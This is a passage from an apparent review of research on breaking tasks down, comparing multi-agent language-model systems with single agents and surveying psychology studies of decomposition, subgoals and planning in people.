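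Cutting at a bridge reduces the amount of text that the agents read. Suppose a task has six steps and each adds the same amount of text. A single agent has no earlier steps in its context at step 1, one at step 2, and so on up to five at step 6, for a total of 15. If a second agent takes over after step 3, each agent reads 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 of its own earlier steps, and the second also reads the result of step 3 at each of its three steps, for a total of 9. The second agent still has to wait for the first, so the split doesn't necessarily save time.

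A real agent can't see the whole graph while working, so Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, which predicts bridges during the task. When only one later step seems to depend on a step, and the steps so far suggest that the connection between the two is a bridge, the agent starts a subagent for the work beyond it. Otherwise it continues alone. Subagents store their results, which other agents look up only when needed.

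Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three more general methods for building teams. They ran the agents on the same software and allowed at most four. The next table gives the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and, in brackets, total tokens in millions. Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks, NL2Repo of writing a whole software project, Deep Research Bench of writing research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay of various everyday tasks.

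| Benchmark | Single agent | Three general methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.7 (483) | 67.5–71.5 (545–637) | 75.5 (511) |
| NL2Repo | 48.7 (1,418) | 41.0–47.4 (1,394–1,577) | 49.2 (1,293) |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 (2,812) | 48.4–54.4 (3,261–3,918) | 55.2 (2,765) |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 53.6 (191) | 52.7–65.9 (221–237) | 71.8 (188) |

On the two programming benchmarks, SAIGE did about as well as a single agent, and all three general methods did worse. On the other two benchmarks, splitting the task usually helped, and SAIGE did best. The pattern was much the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, where SAIGE scored 74.4 on AgentIF-OneDay and a single agent scored 62.3. Yuan and colleagues examined the runs afterwards and found fewer bridges in the programming tasks, where many later steps depend on details from earlier ones.

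The result on AgentIF-OneDay is good evidence that splitting the task itself helps, because SAIGE scored 18 points higher than a single agent while using slightly fewer tokens in total. It wrote more, about 3 million tokens instead of 2 million, but read less. On Deep Research Bench, SAIGE wrote about 20 million tokens and the single agent 7 million, a larger difference than the token totals show. Extra reasoning could therefore explain some of SAIGE's smaller gain there.

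SAIGE's score on AgentIF-OneDay rose as the limit on agents increased from two to four, then fell. It scored 62.5 with a limit of two agents, 69.3 with three, 71.8 with four, 67.3 with five and 64.0 with six. The tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, which would divide them into nearly four parts, so a limit of four fits the theory. Letting subagents start their own subagents lowered the score to 66.4. However, Yuan and colleagues chose the limit of four after pilot tests, and if those used the same tasks, SAIGE's scores may be slightly too high.

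Predicting a bridge that doesn't exist seemed to do more harm than missing a real one. An agent that misses a bridge continues with a longer context, but a false bridge may leave a subagent waiting for information that never arrives.

### A good split and any split

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six systems that automatically design teams of agents with a single model that answers each question five times and takes the most common answer. This baseline also uses some extra computation, so a team has to do more than benefit from repeated attempts to outperform it.

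The automatic teams rarely did better than this simple vote on science questions, programming tasks or web research, although they often cost ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which teams built from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better.

These results might only mean that the tasks were hard to divide. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore created 588 problems that are easy to divide. Each problem has tables of share prices over 30 days and a list of trades by several investors. In a simplified version, Ann bought shares at $50 and wants a 10% profit. The system has to find her purchase, calculate her target price of $55 and look for the first day the shares reached it. It then does the same for the other investors and names the one who reached their target first. The steps for each investor must be done in order, but no investor's result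 depends on another's.

GPT-5 solved 57.0% of these problems with the five-answer vote. The best automatic team added 6.0 percentage points at 1.9 times the cost, but most added nothing measurable. A team the researchers designed themselves solved 96.5% at about the same cost as the vote. In it, a model first turns the question into a fixed format. An ordinary program then starts two agents for each investor, one to look up the prices and one to do the calculations, and picks the winner itself.

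Repeated attempts can't explain this gain, since the baseline had five. But the design also gave some of the work to a program that compares dates without mistakes, so not all of the 39.5 points came from splitting. Its designers also knew exactly how the problems worked. The design needed a capable model too. It raised gpt-oss-120b from 26.1% to 36.1% but didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in looking up prices and calculating.

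Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined how the automatic teams worked. In one system, the agents all agreed immediately about 70% of the time with GPT-4o and over 90% of the time with GPT-5, so they had little to discuss. Calling every agent an "assistant" worked slightly better than giving them specialised roles (54.4% against 53.4%). Another system searched for the best arrangement of agents. In 7 of 14 cases, it chose to ask the same question three times and combine the answers, which is a form of voting. Four of those seven did worse than the ordinary vote.

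In *LAGO*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a main agent splits a task and gives the parts to other agents, and can reuse specialised agents that succeeded on earlier tasks. They changed only the model that does the splitting. DeepSeek-V3.2 alone solved 17 of 50 software tasks, and the system solved 25 when DeepSeek-V3.2 also did the splitting. With the smaller Qwen3-30B as the splitter, the system solved 17, the same as the single agent, and extra training in splitting raised this to 20. Before this training, Qwen3-30B sometimes left out testing or combined separate problems in one vague subtask. Afterwards, it occasionally defined a subtask so narrowly that the agent doing it missed unusual cases.

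In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for everything and removed one part of the system at a time. The full system solved 30 of 50 tasks, compared with 26 without splitting and 24 without the library of earlier agents. With so few tasks, each success rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so a difference of four tasks is weak evidence that splitting helped. The researchers also didn't match the amount of computation across the systems they compared in either experiment.

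Newer models can still divide work badly. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build software that runs a language model and are scored on the income it earns per hour of GPU time. When subagents were optional, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any. When the researchers required at least five subagent tasks under the same budget, Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per hour, but GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09.

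Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had earned most of its income by rebuilding the software from scratch. When it had subagents, it gave them 18 small jobs, such as improving a single component, and no access to the hardware. This produced a set of patches to the original design. Opus 5.5 let its subagents test their work on the hardware while it kept control of the overall system. These seem to be single runs, so the exact amounts may not repeat, but they show how splitting a task can exclude the best solution, because no subagent assigned a small part had reason to replace the whole design.

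### How finely to divide the work

In most comparisons, a team differs from a single agent in several ways at once. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, kept the tools, checks, model and subtasks the same and varied only how many agents shared the work. The task was to determine the value-added tax on a sale, which takes five decisions:

- what kind of goods or services the sale includes
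- which country's rules apply
- what the tax rate is
- whether the sale is exempt
- whether the seller or the customer has to account for the tax

Each system did 40 invented cases five times each. In the systems with two, three and five agents, an ordinary program passed work between the agents and could have them repeat a step that failed a check. The "one agent" version also used this program, but the "plain agent" did not.

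| System | Correct | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One agent | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two agents | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three agents | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five agents | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

Two or three agents did best, which would fit a trade-off like the one in Anchan and Sen's handoff model. But none of the main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the 40 cases were too few to settle the question.

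Dividing the work among more agents also moved the errors, because narrow subtasks were easier to get right but combining their results became harder. In 30 of its 49 incorrect runs, the plain agent's first mistake was about which country's rules applied. With two agents, the first mistake was never about this. With five agents, 39 of the 46 incorrect runs went wrong only at the last decision, where one agent had to combine the results of all the others.

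Dividing the work also made the systems more vulnerable to plausible mistakes. Santos replaced one intermediate result with a wrong one in the correct format, including a believable reference to a rule. Automatic checks usually can't detect such an error. All the divided systems did worse, and the drop was largest for those with the most agents.

He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, asks how many of the facts that agents find reach the final answer. The study is a mathematical model based on records of existing systems, not a new experiment. If agents find *N* facts and *k* levels of agents summarise them, the expected number that survive is

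*C*^*k* × *μ*^(*k* − 1) × *N*^(1 − *δ*).

Here *C* is the chance that a single fact survives one summary, *μ* is the chance that a subagent does what its instructions intended, and *δ* measures how much faster facts get lost as their number grows. From 600 records of research agents, He estimated *C* at 0.571 and *δ* at 0.34. The estimate for *μ*, 0.939, came from 1,012 records of other multi-agent systems.

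With 100 facts, a single agent would use about 12 in its answer. Adding a level of subagents would reduce this to about 6, because each fact would also have to be included in a second summary. The subagents' shorter contexts don't make up for the loss, because in this model the term *N*^(1 − *δ*) is the same however the work is divided. But *C* may be too low, since He's study counted a search result as lost if the agent didn't mention it in its next message, even if the result was useless.

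Subagents protect the main agent from errors. If 2% of facts are wrong, an agent that reads 100 of them avoids all errors only 13% of the time (0.98^100). If ten subagents each summarise ten facts, the main agent reads only ten summaries and avoids all errors 82% of the time. This calculation generously assumes that one wrong fact counts as a complete failure and that a summary of ten facts is no more likely to contain an error than a single fact.

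Subagents can also save tokens on large tasks, because the text a single agent has to reread grows faster than the task. By one estimate, two levels of agents deliver more facts than one level for equal spending once the task involves about 403 facts. Most tasks are much smaller. In 7,244 sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, half of the Claude Code sessions used at most 22 tool results, and half of the Codex sessions used at most 40.

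### Splitting only after a failure

A system can avoid unnecessary splits by first trying the task as a whole. ADaPT, a method from 2023, had a language model attempt a task and made a plan only if the attempt failed. It handled each step of the plan the same way, so it divided only the parts that were still too hard. Hilbert and MechMath also try to prove a whole theorem before dividing it.

Suppose a single agent solves 70% of tasks and costs 1 unit per task, while a team costs 4 units. Trying the single agent first and using the team only for the 30% of tasks it fails costs 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 units per task on average, compared with 4 for always using the team. If the team costs only 1.3 units, starting with the team is cheaper, because trying the single agent first costs 1.39 units on average.

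The system also has to notice that it has failed. Lean rejects an invalid proof and a test can reveal a broken program, but a research report with a missing source may look complete. ADaPT relied on the model to judge whether it had succeeded, the same weakness that led GPT-4o mini to accept wrong answers in its stories. A failed attempt can also have effects that a second one can't undo, such as a deleted file or a sent email.

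The agents in He's data seem to delegate before they run into difficulties. They started subagents in only 7.8% of sessions, and in most of those they did so near the beginning. Doubling the amount of text that tools had returned lowered the odds of starting a subagent by only 3%. An agent that divides its work at the start has to guess where the difficulties will be, but it has the advantage of a short context when it writes the instructions.

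### Extra computation, voting and speed

The best-known case for teams comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on its research system, in which a main agent sends out subagents to search for information. As Santos recounts, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own research tasks. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, though the difference from a single agent was smaller. Research suits a team because agents can follow different leads, and a source that one agent finds can be useful even if the others find nothing. But the team also used more tokens than the single agent, and the comparison doesn't show how well the single agent would have done with the same number.

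To test whether extra tokens explained the two-agent system's advantage on the tax cases, Santos gave the plain agent a longer prompt with worked examples and room for notes. This brought its token use to within 10% of the two-agent system's, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 76.5%. That was 6.5 points below the two-agent system's accuracy, with a plausible range from 16.5 points below to 2.5 points above. The result suggests that splitting the task helps, but it doesn't rule out that the extra tokens explain the difference.

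Another of Santos's tests suggests that a second attempt can help more than dividing the task among agents. To simulate a technical fault, Santos cut off an agent's first attempt and let the program restart it. For the system in which one agent makes all five decisions, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 88.0%, higher than any of the divided systems achieved without a fault. The system used almost three times as many tokens as it had without the fault. Santos designed the test to measure how systems recover, so it doesn't show why the restart helped so much. Still, it would be a mistake to credit a team with gains that one agent could get from a second attempt.

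Voting is a third explanation for a team's success, and it doesn't require dividing the task. MAKER split its task into small steps and voted on each one, so it benefited from both. Jwalapuram and colleagues' automatic teams benefited mostly from voting, which a single model can do with fewer resources. Kim and colleagues' independent teams neither split the task nor compared their answers, which may be one reason they usually did worst. A fair test of splitting should therefore give the undivided system the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing between them.

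Finally, a team can be worth using if it finishes sooner, but this requires the agents to work in parallel, and often they don't. The tax systems took longer with every agent added, even though two of the five decisions could have happened at the same time. SAIGE's main agent waits while its subagent works. In the sessions that He studied, agents that delegated work started just one subagent at a time in 74.5% of cases. A lone subagent can keep the main agent's context short, but it saves time through parallel work only if the main agent does something else in the meantime.

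## Whether breaking tasks down helps people

Correa and colleagues studied which subgoals people choose for themselves. Researchers have tested whether splitting a task improves people's results by giving some people a ready-made split, or telling them to make one, and comparing them with people who did the task without splitting it.

### Estimating a quantity from its parts

Suppose someone has to guess how many lunches a school canteen serves in a year. It serves 500 pupils a day on 180 days, so the right answer is 90,000. The person can estimate the number of pupils and the number of days separately and multiply them, instead of guessing the total directly.

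- *Errors that cancel*: 600 pupils × 150 days = 90,000. The first estimate is 20% too high and the second about 17% too low, so the answer is exactly right.
- *Errors that compound*: 600 pupils × 216 days = 129,600. Both estimates are 20% too high, and the answer is 44% too high.

If two estimates are each typically off by a factor of 2 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and their errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors always go the same way, the product is typically off by a factor of 4. Splitting an estimate into two factors is worthwhile only if a direct guess would typically be further off than the product.

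*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested this on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned people to guess quantities directly or to estimate parts that the researchers had chosen. The table gives the average error as a ratio, so 1 is a perfect answer and 2 means twice or half the true value. Quantities are for the United States unless otherwise noted.

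| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
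| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting the problem into parts reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, though the gain was statistically significant for only three (area, accidents and wheat). MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for the six as about 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

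For three of the four small quantities, splitting made the estimates worse. The estimate for Argentine immigrants went wrong because its parts were no easier to guess than the answer. One part was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of nearly two. Having to guess it is also a weakness of the experiment, since in practice people could look it up.

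Splitting made huge errors rarer but didn't make close answers more common. Over all ten problems, 10.9% of direct guesses and 9.0% of split estimates were within 10% of the true value. Both groups were overconfident, having expected 38.9% and 32.6% of their answers to be that close.

Two earlier studies, including *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975), had found broader benefits. When MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed the data, they found that the benefit came mainly from problems where the answer was a large number and people were very unsure of it. In the other study, from 1988, splitting cut the typical error on six such problems from a factor of 99.3 to 3.0, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five problems with smaller numbers and less disagreement. They divided the problems into these groups after the results were known,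 so the new experiment is the better test. They recommend splitting only if people are very uncertain, the answer probably has at least seven digits, and estimates of the parts vary less than direct guesses.

### Estimating how long a task will take

People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when similar tasks have taken longer than their estimate. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. One possible cause is that people forget some of the task's parts.

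In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested whether *unpacking* a task, or listing its parts first, helps people estimate how long it will take. In one experiment, people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who didn't. Kruger and Evans found the same with other tasks, such as preparing food and getting ready for a date. *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory* counts these among the studies in which unpacking reduced bias, but adds that unpacking helps only "at times".

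People's estimates of how long a task will take seem to depend on which parts of it come to mind. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 Italian students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. One group's description mentioned adding italics and boldface, which is quick. Another group's mentioned inserting phonetic characters, which is slow, and a third group's gave no details. The students who read about the quick part gave shorter estimates than either of the other groups. Mentioning a part therefore seems to draw attention to that part instead of reminding people of all the parts.

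In the second study by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging. Those whose instructions mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, gave longer estimates than those whose instructions mentioned the last step, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Undressing can't explain this, because the students who listed it allowed only about four minutes for it, much less than the difference between the groups. The two groups listed similar numbers of activities, but the group reminded of the last step allowed less time for each. The researchers suggest that people imagine what comes after the mentioned step more fully than what comes before it. In a third study, mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

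These three studies measured predictions, not how long the tasks took, so they can't show which group was more accurate. A longer estimate is an improvement only if the shorter one was too low. Other results are mixed too. Huang (2021) found no reduction in the planning fallacy when online workers unpacked a to-do list. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance, such as traffic, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Unpacking probably helps someone who would otherwise forget a slow part of the task, but a partial list can make the estimate worse.

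### Labelling the steps of an example

In the 1990s, the psychologist Richard Catrambone studied whether students learn more from a worked example if it names the purpose of each group of steps. Suppose an example calculates the average number of bicycles per household. Five households have one bicycle, three have two and two have three:

- (5 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 17
- 17 ÷ 10 = 1.7

A student can memorise this as "multiply, add, divide" and then get stuck on a problem that gives the total directly, because there is nothing to multiply. If the first line is labelled "total number of bicycles", the student is more likely to learn that the aim is to find the total, however it is given. Catrambone used similar examples from probability. Labels mainly helped students with new problems that had the same subgoals but needed different steps, and made less difference on problems that closely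 matched the examples. Even a label with little meaning could help, perhaps because it prompted students to work out why the steps belonged together.

Such labels seemed likely to help in programming, since beginners often copy code without knowing what each part is for. In 2012, Lauren Margulieux, Mark Guzdial and Catrambone found that people who learned to build phone apps from labelled instructions did better on later tasks than people whose instructions had no labels.

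Later results were less consistent. In *Subgoals, Context, and Worked Examples in Learning Computing Problem Solving*, Briana Morrison, Margulieux and Guzdial (2015) gave some students labels for writing loops, asked others to write their own, and gave a third group none. Students who received labels did not show the expected advantage when they had to write code, and the results also depended on how closely the practice problems resembled the examples. In a 2016 report, the team used an easier test in which students put ready-made lines of code in order, and those who had received labels did better than both other groups. The labels may have taught the structure of a solution, which the ordering test measures, but not the command of the programming language that writing code also requires.

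The longest trial, reported in *Reducing Withdrawal and Failure Rates in Introductory Programming with Subgoal Labeled Worked Examples* (Margulieux, Morrison and Adrienne Decker, 2020), followed 265 students for a semester. About half had labelled examples throughout the course. These students scored higher on quizzes within a week of learning each topic, but not significantly higher on exams. Fewer of them failed or dropped out. The exam result may understate the benefit if the labels kept weaker students in the course, because those students would have lowered the group's average. But the researchers compared existing classes instead of assigning students individually at random, so differences between the classes may explain some of the results.

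The labels that helped in these studies came from experts. In the 2016 study, students who had to write their own labels did worse than those who were given them.

### Near and distant goals

A subgoal can also affect how hard someone tries. In *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk (1981) studied 40 children, mostly aged seven to ten, who were weak at mathematics and showed little interest in it. Three groups taught themselves subtraction from the same 42 pages of material over seven sessions. The researchers suggested that one group complete six pages per session and that another complete all 42 by the end. They gave the third group no target. A fourth group didn't use the material.

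Both targets required the same amount of work, since 7 × 6 = 42. But the children with a target for each session progressed faster, solved more subtraction problems afterwards and became more confident. They also chose to do more subtraction when they were free to do something else. The distant target worked no better than having no target.

All three groups had the same pages in the same order, so the design separates the effect of a near goal from that of dividing up the material. Bandura and Schunk's explanation is that a child who finishes six pages has proof of progress after one session, while a child aiming for 42 still has most of the work ahead. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about ten children, and children who already like mathematics might gain less.

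Gary Latham and Gerard Seijts (1999) found something similar with young adults who made toys for money in a simulated business. Participants given only a difficult distant target earned less than those told to do their best, while those given both near and distant targets earned the most.

Reaching a subgoal can also reduce motivation. In *Subgoals as Substitutes or Complements*, Ayelet Fishbach, Ravi Dhar and Ying Zhang (2006) found that people who had succeeded at one subgoal were sometimes less interested in pursuing another that served the same overall goal. For example, someone who has been to the gym may feel free to eat badly. When the researchers drew attention to the overall goal, success at one subgoal instead made people more willing to pursue the next.

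In *Resting on Laurels*, Amir and Ariely (2008) concluded that progress markers can motivate people who are unsure whether they are getting anywhere. But when progress is already obvious, a marker may reduce effort, because people slow down after passing it. This fits the subtraction study, in which the children had little reason to expect success and so had more to gain from visible progress.

### Planning backward from a deadline

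A student with an essay due on the 30th might plan backward from that date, deciding to finish the final draft by the 28th, the first draft by the 21st and the reading by the 14th. Planning forward, the student would start with the reading and continue to the deadline, but the plan could contain the same steps.

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) compared forward and backward planning in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*. People who planned backward were more motivated, had higher expectations of reaching their goal, felt less time pressure and performed better on measures related to the goal. The researchers found that backward planning helped people think more clearly about the necessary tasks, especially when the goal was complex to plan.

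KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* describes five studies with about 300 university students in total. With an average of about 60 students per study, and perhaps 30 planning in each direction, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Motivation and expectations are also easier to change than results.

In all four experiments in *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016), people who planned backward predicted that they would need more time. Only the fourth experiment provides evidence that their predictions were also less biased. Backward planning may therefore reduce the planning fallacy more reliably than listing a task's parts does.

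The two groups of studies suggest different reasons for the benefit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* proposes that a backward planner starts by imagining success, whereas a forward planner has to think about what might prevent it. Wiese and colleagues instead found signs that backward planners paid more attention to obstacles and interruptions. Both could happen at different points in planning, but the explanation remains unsettled.

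None of this shows that people find solutions more easily by working backward. A student planning an essay already knows roughly what the steps are and only has to arrange them, whereas solvers of the physics problems that Larkin and colleagues studied had to discover which steps would lead to the answer.

### One person doing many small tasks

Dividing routine work into very small pieces can make it slower but more accurate. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, had 110 online workers do one of three kinds of task, both whole and as a series of *microtasks*:

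- *Arithmetic* (42 people): add up ten prices on a receipt, or add one price at a time to a running total.
- *Sorting* (28 people): order seven lines by how many odd numbers each contains, or compare two lines at a time while a program works out the order.
- *Transcription* (40 people): type out a 30-second recording, or type out five short sections of it.

Each person did both versions with and without interruptions, in random order. Microtasks took longer overall. The researchers reported that the arithmetic took about 42 seconds longer, but the difference in their statistical model was about 19 seconds. Transcription times did not differ significantly. People given the whole recording paused and restarted it several times, so they were already splitting the task themselves.

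People made fewer errors with microtasks in all three kinds of task. In the statistical model, for example, the share of wrong receipt totals falls from about 10% to 5%. About 77% of participants preferred the microtasks, and they rated the work as 6% to 9% less demanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps let people write down what they would otherwise have to remember. In the arithmetic task, people write down a running total, much like the intermediate results in a language model's chain of thought. People doing microtasks also had to follow a good method, whereas those given the whole task could choose a fast but careless one.

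The interruptions were short sums that appeared eight times during a task. They seemed to slow people on whole tasks but not on microtasks, perhaps because someone doing a microtask is always close to a natural stopping point. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.10), although interruptions clearly slowed the whole arithmetic task. The interruptions had no detectable effect on errors.

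All these tasks have one right answer and an obvious way to split them up, and the researchers split them up for the participants. Cheng and colleagues note that microtasks might not help people sort only three lines, since people can keep that many in mind.

### Many people who each see one part

A person who does all the microtasks in a series can remember the earlier ones. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied what happens when each part of a task goes to a different person. It hoped that AI systems could eventually answer difficult, open-ended questions through many small steps that are easy to check. Researchers call this approach *factored cognition*, and Ought first tried it with people.

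In a relay experiment from late 2018, volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, leaving their notes and code for the next person. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of the volunteers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so some of the unsolved problems may not have received enough time.

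Handing over the work caused many of the difficulties. One participant recalled spending the full ten minutes reading ten pages of notes. Another problem passed through 41 people without being solved, probably because of a one-line coding mistake that nobody found in time. The relay worked better when someone left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought (2018) pointed out that some volunteers might not have been able to solve the problems alone, so not every failure is evidence against splitting up the work. The experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone.

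In a second set of experiments, Ought split reading comprehension questions from a university entrance exam into sub-questions. Seven to ten people worked in each one-hour session, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so most sessions ended before the group had an answer. Ought believed that its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice. It concluded that the time limit on each piece of work had made the process unnecessarily frantic, and planned to replace it with a limit on how much text each person could read.

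In 2019, Ought switched from solving tasks to judging answers, which is often easier. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts had correctly described a critic's opinion of a music album. The experts could read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge, who could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each one, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

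Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that this had not yet worked reliably, for three main reasons:

- Participants didn't develop good strategies through practice. Many of their tactics suited only this game, and even Ought's staff found it hard to invent better ones.
- Even skilled people made avoidable mistakes, which could hand the dishonest expert a win.
- The number of sub-questions grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 pieces of work over more than two months without settling the original question.

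Ought responded by having its staff design strategies, giving the same piece of work to several people, and letting the experts agree to explore only one line of questions.

The next experiment, in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was much simpler. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims, each backed by its own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step too weak, the whole claim counted as false.

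| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges, working separately, could detect some bad arguments, but they rejected more than half of the true claims. This is likely when one step judged weak is enough to reject a claim. The arguments with smaller claims had about four steps on average. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time, they accept all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

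Splitting the argument into smaller claims added little to the benefit of the quotations. The four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and some judges of the split arguments saw more text. Ought also chose the cut-off for a weak step after seeing the results. With three other settings, accuracy on the split arguments ranged from 55% to 67%.

Ought examined the judges' errors in one of these settings. Judges had accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they hadn't noticed that important evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but meant immature adults. Clues to their age were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. The judges had also rejected 12 true claims. In eight of these cases,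 the experts had made mistakes in constructing the argument, and in six the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small set of quotations.

Ought proposed allowing written explanations in rebuttals, making each step simpler, and using larger trees. Larger trees would give more room for context, but they would also add steps at which a judge could wrongly reject a true claim. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

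### Accuracy, speed, learning and persistence

The table sorts these results by what the researchers measured.

| Measure | Splitting or subgoals helped | They made no clear difference or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guessing large, unfamiliar numbers; simple microtasks; some time estimates | Guessing smaller numbers; time estimates that focus on a quick or late part |
| Speed | Possibly when interruptions are frequent | Arithmetic and sorting as microtasks; reading questions divided among several people |
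| Learning | Solving new kinds of problem after labelled examples; programming quizzes; subtraction with near goals | Writing code in the 2015 study; programming exams |
| Persistence | Children with near goals; students at risk of leaving a course; motivation after backward planning | Effort after reaching a subgoal, if the overall goal is out of mind |
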